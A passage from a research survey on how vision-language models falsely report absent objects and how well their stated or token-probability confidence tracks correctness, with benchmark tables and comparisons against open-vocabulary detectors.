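| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 (10B) | 87.7% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 98.0% |

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest POPE score of the 18 models in the full results and the highest DASH-B score. Ovis2-8B has the highest POPE score but reports more than half of the absent objects in DASH-B as present. Larger models aren't reliably better, since InternVL2.5 does worse with 78 billion parameters than with 26 billion.

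The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o-mini, because the absent-object pictures in DASH-B were selected for having fooled several open models, and other open models built from similar parts probably share their weaknesses. As with COCO-FP, this selection also means the 23% isn't a typical error rate.

A model's answer can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the picture. PaliGemma's training included questions of the form "Is [object] in the image?". On pictures that had fooled the model, it answered "yes" 28% to 35% of the time with that wording, compared with 86% to 88% for "Can a [object] be seen in the image?". Training had taught the model to reject absent objects, but much of that ability did not carry over to the other wording. LLaVA-NeXT, which had no such training, stayed wrong in most cases with either wording.

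### Questions that take the object for granted

A yes-or-no question at least offers "no" as an answer. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compare such questions with ones that assume the object is there. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has two sets of 3,000 COCO images and asks four questions about each image. For a picture of a baseball game, the questions are:

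- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" (present)
- "Is a statue present in the image?" (absent and unrelated)
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" (absent but plausible)
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" (the same absent cap, now assumed to be there)

To choose the plausible object, the software measures how much more often two objects appear together than chance would predict. This is their *pointwise mutual information*:

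PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If caps appear in 2% of pictures, bats in 1% and both in 0.5%, they appear together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 25. For each absent candidate, the software adds up its PMI with every object in the picture, then picks the one with the highest total. For the last question, a language model judges whether the reply rejects the assumption that a cap is present, as in *PVFH-Bench*.

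The table gives the percentage of right answers for the set that draws its objects from COCO's labels.

| Model | Present | Absent, unrelated | Absent, plausible | Absent, assumed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

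The best model on the last question still described an absent object in about a third of cases. InternVL3.5-8B, the newest of the five, did worse than both Qwen models on plausible and assumed objects.

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision is adequate and that most errors come from learned associations and the wording of the prompt. The evidence for the effect of wording is strong because the last two questions are about the same absent object in the same picture, so neither the labels nor the picture can explain Qwen2-VL's drop from 86.8% to 59.3%.

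The drop from unrelated to plausible objects is harder to interpret. Software rather than people checked that the objects were absent, and a picture of a baseball game is much more likely to contain a cap than a statue, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers. Plausible objects can also look like things that are in the picture. A model that reports a cap may have mistaken a batter's helmet for one.

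### Asking where the object is

*FindIt* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for box coordinates, covers three commercial models and six open ones. Most of its datasets ask only for objects that are present. The exception is D3, where some descriptions match nothing in the picture. D3 averages 0.47 correct boxes per description, so at least 53% of them must match nothing.

The table compares F1 scores on D3 with those on RefCOCO and its variants, where every description matches exactly one object.

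| Model | RefCOCO, average F1 | D3, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 86.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 86.5 | 36.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 84.3 | 39.6 |

These scores don't directly measure how often a model returned an empty list, but a rough calculation shows how much F1 can depend on it. Suppose 470 of 1,000 descriptions match one object each and the other 530 match nothing. A model that draws one box for every description and correctly locates 400 of the 470 objects has an F1 of 2 × 400 / (1,000 + 470), or 54%. If it instead returned an empty list for all 530 descriptions that match nothing, its F1 would be 2 × 400 / (470 + 470), or 85%.

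The open models locate about 85% of objects on RefCOCO but score between 36 and 47 on D3. We would expect this gap if they draw a box for most descriptions of absent objects, but it could also arise because D3's descriptions may be harder to understand and some match several objects.

Reasoning before answering made almost no difference to Qwen3.5's score on RefCOCO but raised its D3 score by nearly 11 points, possibly because reasoning helps the model detect that nothing fits the description.

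*FindIt* treats a reply that its software can't read as an empty list, so a garbled answer to an absent-object prompt counts as correct. At most about 4% of D3 replies were unreadable for the models in the table. The requested box format can also affect scores. On a small sample of ordinary pictures, Qwen3-VL's F1 fell from 74.6 to 17.2 when the prompt asked for a corner plus width and height instead of two corners, largely because the model kept giving two corners. A low score on present objects may therefore be due to formatting, but any box for an absent object is wrong in every format.

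### Asking for several objects, or for everything

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on naming several objects at once. They drew red boxes around five objects in a picture and asked the model to choose a name for each from a list of 50. They also asked about the same objects one at a time.

Most models did worse when asked about five objects together than about one at a time. On a random mix of objects in pictures from the source datasets' training portions, LLaVA-34B's accuracy fell from 55.1% with one object to 40.0% with five, while GPT-4o's rose from 60.8% to 71.3%. On pictures from outside the training portions, GPT-4o's two results were almost equal (63.5% and 63.3%). Its predecessor GPT-4V scored slightly lower with five objects than with one. The warning that asking about several objects at once raises errors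 therefore holds for many open models of 2024 but not for GPT-4o.

On pictures from outside the training portions, GPT-4o named 80.3% of objects correctly when all five were of the same kind, but 54.5% when each was of a different kind.

The open LLaVA models relied partly on repeating earlier names. Chen and colleagues gave them the correct names of four identical objects and then asked about a fifth, different one. Accuracy on the fifth object fell almost to zero, compared with 23% when the researchers asked about such objects separately, and nearly all the wrong answers repeated the earlier name.

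Every red box marks a real object, so these errors are not quite false detections. In one example, GPT-4V called a whisk a "fork" when asked to name several kitchen tools, although it recognised the whisk when a question named it. If the picture contains no fork, that answer falsely claims one is present, but the accuracy figures don't separate such cases from mix-ups between objects in the same picture.

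A request for a full description doesn't name an object for the model to confirm or deny. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had five open models describe 2,000 random COCO images each, and checked every mention of COCO's 80 classes. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 claimed were there, 28.2% were absent according to COCO's labels. For the other four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, the share was between 5.7% and 8.9%.

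Newer models have improved by more than scores on CHAIR, a widely used measure from 2018, suggest. CHAIR compares the objects a description mentions with those in the picture, so it can count "a bench for people to sit on" as a false report of people, or "no cars are visible" as a false report of cars. Such mentions make up 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's total but 4.2% to 5.0% of the newer models'.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Hsu and colleagues found that CHAIR flagged 49% of these harmless mentions and 68% of the real errors. About 5 in every 100 mentions are harmless in this way and about 6.3 are real errors, so CHAIR would flag roughly 2.5 harmless mentions and 4.3 real errors. More than a third of the absent objects it counts as errors would then come from text that never said the object was present. For LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives about 2%.

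### Why models agree that the object is there

Language habits are one likely cause. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, collected false objects from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and had the model continue the same text without the picture. In 91% of cases, the false object was still among the likely next words, which suggests the preceding text was enough to make it plausible. But the list of likely words can be long, and the figure would be more informative alongside the same measurement for objects the model named correctly.

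Attention to the image may also be weak. Chen and colleagues found that the image received less than 20% of LLaVA-13B's attention when the model produced its answer, and slightly less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

Many of the DASH results can be explained by objects that usually occur together. LLaVA-NeXT reported dogsleds in pictures of snowshoes and shallots in pictures of kitchens. Other errors look more like poor vision. PaliGemma reported an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots, a sausage in pictures of baobab trees and a hockey puck in pictures of stacked oranges. Boots and apples don't usually appear together, so colour or shape more likely caused the mistake. Khayatan and colleagues' claim that vision is mostly good enough may hold for their test, but it doesn't cover these cases.

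A question that names the wrong thing can also mislead a model that could otherwise have answered correctly. Kim and colleagues built 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. LLaVA-1.5 answered open questions, such as "What is the dog lying on?", correctly 88.6% of the time. When a yes-or-no question named the wrong thing, it correctly answered "no" only 48.0% of the time.

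### Signs of absence inside the model

Kim and colleagues then looked for a record of the absence inside LLaVA-1.5. They compared how strongly its internal units, or neurons, responded to a word such as "bed" when the picture showed a bed and when it didn't. For each neuron, they sorted the responses into bins and calculated

S = 1 − Σₖ √(pₖ × qₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of responses in bin k for present and absent words. A neuron that responds the same way to both has S = 0, and one whose responses never overlap has S = 1. The neurons with high scores were mostly in the model's middle layers.

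To test whether these neurons affect the answer, the researchers switched off 900 of them, about 0.25% of the total. Accuracy on questions with an absent word fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling the neurons' activity raised it to 50.5%, while changing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The neurons therefore contribute modestly to a "no" answer.

Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of the high-scoring neurons and changed the model's answer to "no" whenever the classifier detected an absent word. The share of correct answers to questions with an absent word rose from 48.0% to 77.5%. In many cases, then, the model's internal state distinguished the absent object even though the model answered that it was present.

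Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from image descriptions. They trained a classifier on each of a model's 32 layers to tell whether a named object was in the picture. When the model had reported an absent object, the best classifier was right about 80% of the time. Accuracy was higher in earlier layers than in later ones. In a separate analysis, the correct word was often more probable than the false one between layers 20 and 28, but no longer was by the final layer.

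These classifiers may pick up on wording as well as visual information. Hsu and colleagues tested a classifier on a language model that never saw the picture. At a setting that flagged only 10% of correct mentions, it still flagged 46% to 60% of mentions such as "possibly a remote control", which name an object without claiming it is there. Wording alone can therefore reveal a lot about which objects are doubtful. This is less of a problem for Kim and colleagues' results because the same word appears with and without the matching object.

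### Denying objects that are present

Overruling a model so that it says "no" more often can also make it deny objects that are present. On POPE's adversarial questions, Kim and colleagues' classifier raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on absent objects from 68.8% to 91.5% but lowered it on present ones from 90.7% to 78.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.8%. Qwen2-VL already rejected most absent objects, so the classifier's added errors on present objects outweighed its gains on absent ones, and overall accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.5%.

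Even without such interference, models say that some present objects are absent, mainly those that are hard to see. In tests by DASH's developers, PaliGemma recognised 90% of objects in ImageNet pictures, 84% in COCO and 69% in Objects365, where objects often fill only a small part of the picture. On DASH-B, whose present objects are all clearly visible, most models recognised more than 95% of them.

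The developers also reversed their search to find pictures in which an object is plainly visible but the model answers "no". Using a version of LLaVA-NeXT, they found groups of such pictures for durians, lamps, cellos and chickens. They offer this only as a proof of concept, partly because the reversed search relies on OWLv2 to confirm that the object is there, and OWLv2 was less reliable at that.

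## Does a multimodal model's confidence track whether the object is there?

In some multimodal models, wrong answers about what a picture contains tend to have lower probabilities than right ones, so a low probability is a useful sign of an error. In others, the probability distinguishes right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. When a model is asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the figure is usually too high.

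### Four ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, ended each question with a request for a confidence between 0 and 100%. This works with both closed and open models, but not every model reliably gives a readable figure. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, got one from SmolVLM, a small open model, in only one of five pilot attempts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, found that models often gave inflated figures for their own answers, so they worded the question to ask about "the model's answer", as if another model had given it.

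The second method reads the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. For a yes-or-no question, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses the first token of the reply:

P(Yes) = Σ p(yes tokens) / [Σ p(yes tokens) + Σ p(no tokens)]

The sums cover variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES". The confidence in a "yes" is P(Yes), and in a "no" it is 1 − P(Yes). *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) argues that the choice of variants affects the results, and compares a two-token set with an eight-token set. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.45, "yes" 0.45 and "No" 0.10. Counting every variant gives a P(Yes) of 0.90, but counting only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.82.

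For longer answers, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calculated P(Yes) for that question. Open models always give access to these probabilities, but providers of closed models may withhold them, and the researchers couldn't get them for GPT-4V.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the answers are sentences, a language model first groups those with the same meaning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, calculate the entropy of the groups,

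u = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. This measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain.

The fourth method also collects several answers, but changes the input each time. Zhang and colleagues rotate or blur the picture, adjust its brightness and reword the question. An answer that stays the same across these changes counts as confident. Like repeated sampling, this needs only the model's replies, so it works with closed models.

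Zhang and colleagues compared three of these methods on GPT-4o using MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 49.5% with stated confidence, 52.8% with repeated sampling and 56.1% with changed inputs. The open model InternVL scored 52.3%, 60.6% and 63.5% on the same questions. Changing the inputs worked best for both models, but no method separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones well. MM-Vet isn't a test of absent objects, so the methods could do better or worse on questions about them.

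### An example of disagreement

Suppose a kitchen photograph shows no refrigerator, but the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is one. The four methods might give these (invented) results:

| Method | Result | Confidence that a refrigerator is present |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | "Yes (95%)" | 0.95 |
| Read the token probabilities | yes 0.57, no 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Ask ten times | 6 yes, 4 no | 0.60 |
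| Ask with ten changed inputs | 3 yes, 7 no | 0.30 |

The second and third methods agree because sampling a one-word answer draws from the token probabilities, so ten samples roughly estimate a number that the software could read directly. Sampling is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities or when the model reasons before it answers. Changing the inputs gives a lower result because, in this example, the "yes" depends on details of the picture or wording that shouldn't matter. The model generates the stated 95% as text, and it need not match the token probabilities.

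On yes-or-no questions, entropy can make a model look fairly confident even when its answers are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues divide entropy by the maximum possible for the number of samples. If that maximum assumes ten different answers, the 6–4 split has an uncertainty of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a 5–5 split reaches only 0.30, because there are just two possible answers.

Models differ in how closely their stated and internal confidence agree. Zhao and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two on POPE. It was 0.70 to 0.78 for InternVL2, depending on how POPE chose the absent objects, 0.36 to 0.55 for Phi-3.5-vision, 0.11 to 0.26 for Qwen2-VL, and 0.06 to 0.11 for the older Qwen-VL. A result for one kind of confidence therefore may not hold for the other, even in the same model.

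### Stated confidence in GPT-4V and Gemini

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran one of the first tests of stated confidence on images in December 2023. They used 39 of their own photographs from Japan, which couldn't have been in the training data. The questions were difficult, such as how many lanterns were on a river or where a picture was taken.

Since ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, they introduced the *net calibration error* (NCE), which keeps the sign of the gap in each bin:

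NCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))

A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. The bins cancel out of this formula, so the NCE equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 11.3 | −11.3 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 38.4 | −38.4 |

For both models, the NCE is the same size as the ECE, so no bin was underconfident. An underconfident bin would raise the ECE but pull the NCE towards zero.

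With only 39 questions, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 16 points, so GPT-4V's 11-point gap could be due to chance. Gemini's 38-point gap is too large for that.

Asked to count a large flock of birds, GPT-4V said that an exact count wasn't feasible and gave a confidence of 0%. Gemini answered 100, with 80% confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro count GPT-4V's refusal as perfectly calibrated, because an answer with no chance of being right should have a confidence of zero. In another case GPT-4V was overconfident, reporting one octopus with 100% confidence in a picture that showed five.

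Later models have improved somewhat. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) still found overconfidence across a wide range of stated confidences. However, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are trained to reason about images, had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than models without that training. The gap was clearest on two mathematical tests where all the models had similar accuracy, so better calibration there wasn't just a result of answering more questions correctly.

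### Token probabilities on POPE

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether the probability of a model's chosen answer separates right from wrong answers on POPE.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 88% | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 88% | 0.820 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 0.710 |
| Idefics3-8B | 89% | 0.657 |
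| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 0.544 |

Accuracy doesn't predict how useful the probabilities are. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL were both right on 88% of questions, but a user could filter out many of LLaVA-NeXT's errors by probability and almost none of Qwen3-VL's. The estimate for Qwen3-VL is imprecise because it rests on about 43 wrong answers out of 359. A score based on how far Qwen3-VL's answer shifted when Zhang blurred the picture did better than its probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.636.

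Probabilities can also rank answers usefully while being far too high. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave all 2,000 of its answers on VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, a confidence of at least 0.9. The mean was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, and a threshold of 0.9 would have removed none of the wrong ones. Answers at 0.98 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin but might still differ in reliability, so the bins alone don't support the paper's conclusion that this confidence can't separate good answers from bad ones. Zhang's AUROC of 0.710 for the same model on POPE suggests that the ranking can be informative.

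### When the object is harder to see

Confidence based on the picture should fall when the picture gets worse. Ferdous tested this on two small models with six kinds of image degradation. In severely underexposed pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% and SmolVLM's from 97% to 42%, but their confidence barely changed. Their token probabilities were somewhat useful for predicting errors in other conditions, but no better than chance in these dark pictures.

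Zhang blurred only the part of the picture that the question asked about. The measure, called the *visual sensitivity index*, compares the model's next-word probabilities before and after the blur:

VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x′, q) )

Here f gives the probabilities, x is the original picture, x′ the blurred one and q the question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhang counts a model as insensitive to the region when the index is below 0.05, which happened on about 42% of POPE questions across the six models. The index also had almost no correlation with stated confidence on POPE (between −0.08 and 0.05), so the models didn't state lower confidence when blurring the region had little effect on their answer.

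To find where the information gets lost, Zhang used 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive. A simple classifier trained on each model's image features could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the image encoder captures the change but the language model often fails to use it. But detecting blur is easier than detecting that an object is gone, so the classifier's success doesn't prove that the features contained the right answer.

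The test is also hard to interpret for questions about absent objects, which make up half of POPE. If there's no refrigerator in the kitchen, blurring part of the kitchen should leave the answer at "no", so insensitivity to the blur is correct. Zhang chose the region to blur with Grounding DINO, which often draws boxes for absent objects, and in those cases the blur covers something else. When the detector found nothing, Zhang blurred the whole picture.

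Removing the image is a cleaner test because any remaining confidence must come from the question and the model's priors. On POPE, *HalluPrism* (2026) reports that confidence is often high even when much of it remains without the image.

### Training a model to lower its confidence

Zhao and colleagues tried to teach models to link their stated confidence to how clearly an object is visible. They located the object with Grounding DINO, outlined it with a segmentation model, and added random noise to that area only. The amount of noise depended on a target confidence c:

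number of noise steps = maximum × (1 − c/100), rounded to a whole number

At a target confidence of 100%, the object gets no noise, and at 0% it gets the maximum. The model was first trained to output the target for each picture, then to prefer the target c to 100 − c. For a target of 80%, for example, it learned to prefer "80%" to "20%".

The table shows the ECE of stated confidence on POPE before and after training.

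| Model | Random absent objects | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 → 0.423 | 0.525 → 0.429 | 0.548 → 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.412 → 0.405 | 0.477 → 0.417 | 0.477 → 0.395 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.180 → 0.095 | 0.377 → 0.227 | 0.379 → 0.240 |
| InternVL2 | 0.070 → 0.064 | 0.133 → 0.089 | 0.185 → 0.129 |

Calibration improved in every case, but the two Qwen models were still off by about 40 points. Zhao and colleagues also had the models give a confidence for each possible answer and checked how often the right answer got the highest confidence. For Qwen2-VL on adversarial questions, that share rose from 4% to 72%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give 50%, so the 4% probably means the model often gave both answers the same confidence.

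The location of the noise mattered. In a comparison on Qwen2-VL, neither spreading noise over the whole picture nor training on the same data without noise improved calibration.

The large remaining errors may come from the targets. A target of 50% means half the maximum number of noise steps, which isn't the same as a 50% chance of recognising the object. If a steak is still obvious at that level, this target trains the model to be underconfident about it. The noisy steak is also still in the picture, so the training mostly covers objects that are hard to see rather than absent ones.

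On questions about objects' attributes from the AMBER test, Qwen-VL's Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, fell from 0.473 to 0.278. This was an improvement, but still slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by always stating 50% confidence.

### Confidence can change separately from the answer

If a model's stated confidence were a judgement of its answer, replacing the answer should usually change the confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using mathematical problems with images. They replaced one part of Qwen3-VL-4B's output (its description of the image, its reasoning or its final answer) with an alternative, and measured how much the model's stated confidence changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

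Swapping the answer left the confidence nearly unchanged in 58% to 72% of comparisons, compared with about 40% for the description and only 18% to 23% for the reasoning. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the model trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that asks for separate confidences in what the model saw and in how it reasoned. Its confidence was even less responsive, with little change in 78% to 89% of comparisons for the answer and 82% to 90% for the description. A larger model trained the same way had an ECE of only 0.081. A model's confidence can therefore be well calibrated on average but hardly depend on the particular answer, perhaps because the model has learned how often it gets each type of problem right.

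Some of this stability may be reasonable, because the comparisons used alternative answers, and two wrong answers should both get the same low confidence. The problems were also mathematical, so the percentages may not carry over to questions about whether an object is present.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, showed for four open models that slight, deliberate changes to a picture can also reverse the confidence ranking without changing a word of the answer. Median AUROC fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to 0.09 or lower. An AUROC near zero means that wrong answers almost always have higher confidence than right ones.

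This worst case has to be created deliberately, and it doesn't show how much confidence varies between ordinary photographs. On unaltered POPE pictures, the four models had median AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.80 across seven confidence scores, some of which come from classifiers trained on the model's internal state. So these models' confidence contained information about their errors, and the answer didn't determine how confident a model was.

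### Separating present and absent objects

Most of these studies pool questions about present and absent objects, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Zhao and colleagues' results on POPE give indirect evidence about absent objects. The test's three versions use largely the same present objects, so differences between them should come mainly from the absent ones. Before training, InternVL2's ECE was 0.070 with random absent objects and 0.185 with adversarial ones. If the errors all run in the same direction, the gap between confidence and accuracy on absent objects alone must have grown by about twice the difference, or 23 points. ECE rises by a similar amount for Phi-3.5-vision and less for Qwen2-VL, but doesn't rise for Qwen-VL. In most of these models, then, stated confidence seems least reliable for the absent objects that are easiest to imagine in the scene.

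A multimodal model can also be overconfident when it answers "no". Zhang gives six examples of questions that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly with a probability above 0.99, including some where the models answered "no" about objects in plain view. A wrong "no" at 0.99 is overconfident as an answer but extremely underconfident as a score for presence, because it gives a fully visible object a 1% chance of being there.

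The chest X-ray study calculates AUROC separately for each medical finding, comparing images that show the finding with images that don't. If the findings were pooled, a model could score well without using the image, just by giving common findings a higher P(Yes) than rare ones. The same measure would suit objects. POPE's "popular" questions name absent objects that are common in other images, so P(Yes) could again reflect how common an object is rather than whether it is in the image.

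### Evidence of underconfidence

The clearest measurement of underconfidence comes from a very small model, SmolVLM2-500M. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, it was right on 92.2% of the COCO test, but most of its confidences were between 0.37 and 0.63, giving an ECE of 0.431. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would have discarded most of its correct answers. Part of this underconfidence could come from how the probabilities were read. If a model splits its probability about evenly between "Yes" and "yes", software that reads only the more likely one will report about half the model's real confidence.

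Chandu and colleagues edited objects out of pictures and asked open questions about the missing objects, so that the right answer was "I don't know". They report that models were often overconfident when they answered anyway, and much less confident when they correctly responded "I don't know".

Their figures for Qwen-VL-Chat support the second claim. Its ECE on unanswerable questions was 0.79, and its F1 score for recognising them was 66%, so it must have recognised at least 49% of them. Even if the model had been completely certain of every wrong answer, overconfidence could account for at most 0.51 of the ECE. The remaining 0.28 or more must come from underconfidence in right answers, provided that the ECE and F1 score cover the same questions. Further training on unanswerable questions lowered the ECE to 0.31.

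However, this test doesn't measure confidence in a plain "no". It mixes five kinds of unanswerable question, only one of which involves removed objects. The confidence also comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct, and a model might reject "I don't know" only because it doesn't look like an answer.

In Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's study, GPT-4, a closed model, was underconfident when classifying the sentiment of sentences. It got 92.0% right with a mean stated confidence of 78.5%, an NCE of +13.5. On mathematical word problems it was overconfident, with an NCE of −6.8. Because the direction of the error can change with the task, GPT-4V's overconfidence on images in the same study doesn't show how confident it would be when correctly answering "no" about a missing refrigerator.

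GPT-4o may be underconfident about whether objects are present, but this hasn't been shown. Zhang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.7% for its stated confidence on MM-Vet, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the questions weren't about whether objects were present. A cautious reply such as "I can't see one clearly" doesn't establish underconfidence either. Testers would have to collect many such replies with their stated confidence and find that the model was right more often than that confidence implied.

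## Are detectors or multimodal models better calibrated about absent objects?

No published study appears to have compared the confidence of open-vocabulary detectors and GPT-4o when both are asked for the same absent objects. Some tests give both kinds of system the same pictures but don't record comparable confidence, and one records GPT-4o's confidence but doesn't include a detector. Results also differ on which kind is better at rejecting absent objects, probably in part because the tests query the systems in different ways.

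### GPT-4o, OWLv2 and YOLOE on the same pictures

*MissingBench-Verified*, the set of 118 pictures of objects missing a part, is the only one of these tests that includes both GPT-4o and open-vocabulary detectors. Guo and colleagues asked ten multimodal models their three-option question about both the original and the edited pictures. For the detectors OWLv2 and YOLOE, they checked only whether any box for the part, wherever it was, scored above a threshold.

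| System | Right when the part is present | Right when the part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% |
| OWLv2, threshold 0.3 | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2, lower threshold | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE, default threshold | 8% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE, very low threshold | 69.5% | 54.2% |

GPT-4o was right 76% of the time on average across the two sets of pictures, and the weakest multimodal models were right 71% of the time. OWLv2 was right at most 66% of the time, even with its threshold chosen on the test pictures.

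The detectors mainly err by missing parts that are present. At its default threshold, YOLOE almost never reports a removed part, but it also reports very few of the parts that are present, and it failed to find a Windows start button even at a threshold of 0.01. Guo and colleagues think the detectors haven't learned what some of the parts are, whereas the multimodal models have learned this well and have a prior that the parts will be present.

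Even so, GPT-4o isn't better for every purpose. It reports 41.5% of the removed parts as visible, and it has no threshold that a user could raise to reduce that rate. A user who can accept false reports on only 16% of such pictures, which is OWLv2's rate at a threshold of 0.3, could get there by randomly discarding 61% of GPT-4o's "visible" answers. But GPT-4o would then find only 36% of the present parts, compared with OWLv2's 47%. Randomly discarding a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's "visible" answers also gives 16% false reports, and it would still find 63% of the present parts.

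GPT-4o's answers, treated as yes or no, have an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for OWLv2's scores. But the sample is small, and the margin of error on GPT-4o's 58.5% alone is about 9 points.

Guo and colleagues didn't ask the models for a confidence, so these results don't measure calibration. The closest substitute is the "hard to see" option, which a model might choose when it is unsure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the worst accuracy on edited pictures, yet it called the removed part "clearly visible" in only 16.1% of them, the lowest share of the ten models. GPT-4o did so in 24.6% and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 51.7%. If "hard to see" expresses doubt, Claude made the fewest confident errors despite being the least accurate. But the published results for the original pictures combine the two "visible" options, so we can't tell whether Claude chooses "hard to see" just as often when the part is present.

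### Telling the model what a detector found

Guo and colleagues also gave the multimodal models a simulated detector result, which was always that the part had not been detected. GPT-4o's accuracy on edited pictures rose from 58.5% to 65.3% when it received the result before answering, and to 66.9% when it received the result afterwards and could revise its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.2% when it could revise its answer, the best score in the study. Guo and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that the false belief is deeply embedded.

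Some distrust of a detector is reasonable, though. OWLv2 at 0.3 returns nothing for 83.8% of removed parts but also for 52.6% of present ones. With equal numbers of each, the part would be missing in only 61% of "not detected" results. The simulated detector was perfect, but the models had no way to verify that. Guo and colleagues tested the simulated detector only on edited pictures, so the results don't show how often a mistaken "not detected" would change a model's correct answer to a wrong one.

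Tools for cropping and adjusting the picture didn't help much either, changing the results of three models by five points or less. In one case the crop plainly showed that an aeroplane's horizontal stabilizer was missing, but the model attributed this to the cropping. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's accuracy, which was 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% with the most.

### GPT-4o's confidence when nothing on the list fits

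Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, gave GPT-4o a picture and a list of 200 ImageNet classes, plus the option "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 for every entry. Some pictures showed something on the list. The others were meant to show something else, so that all 200 classes would be absent. The researchers rescaled the confidences and scored each picture by the highest confidence in any of the 200 classes. This score should be high for pictures of listed objects and close to zero for the others.

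They ran several 2024 models on 23,031 pictures. They also included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It scores a whole picture by vector similarity, much as OWLv2 scores a region, but it isn't a detector. The last column of the table shows how many unlisted pictures pass a threshold that keeps 95% of the listed ones.

| Model | Usable replies | Accuracy on listed objects | AUROC, listed against unlisted | Unlisted pictures let through |
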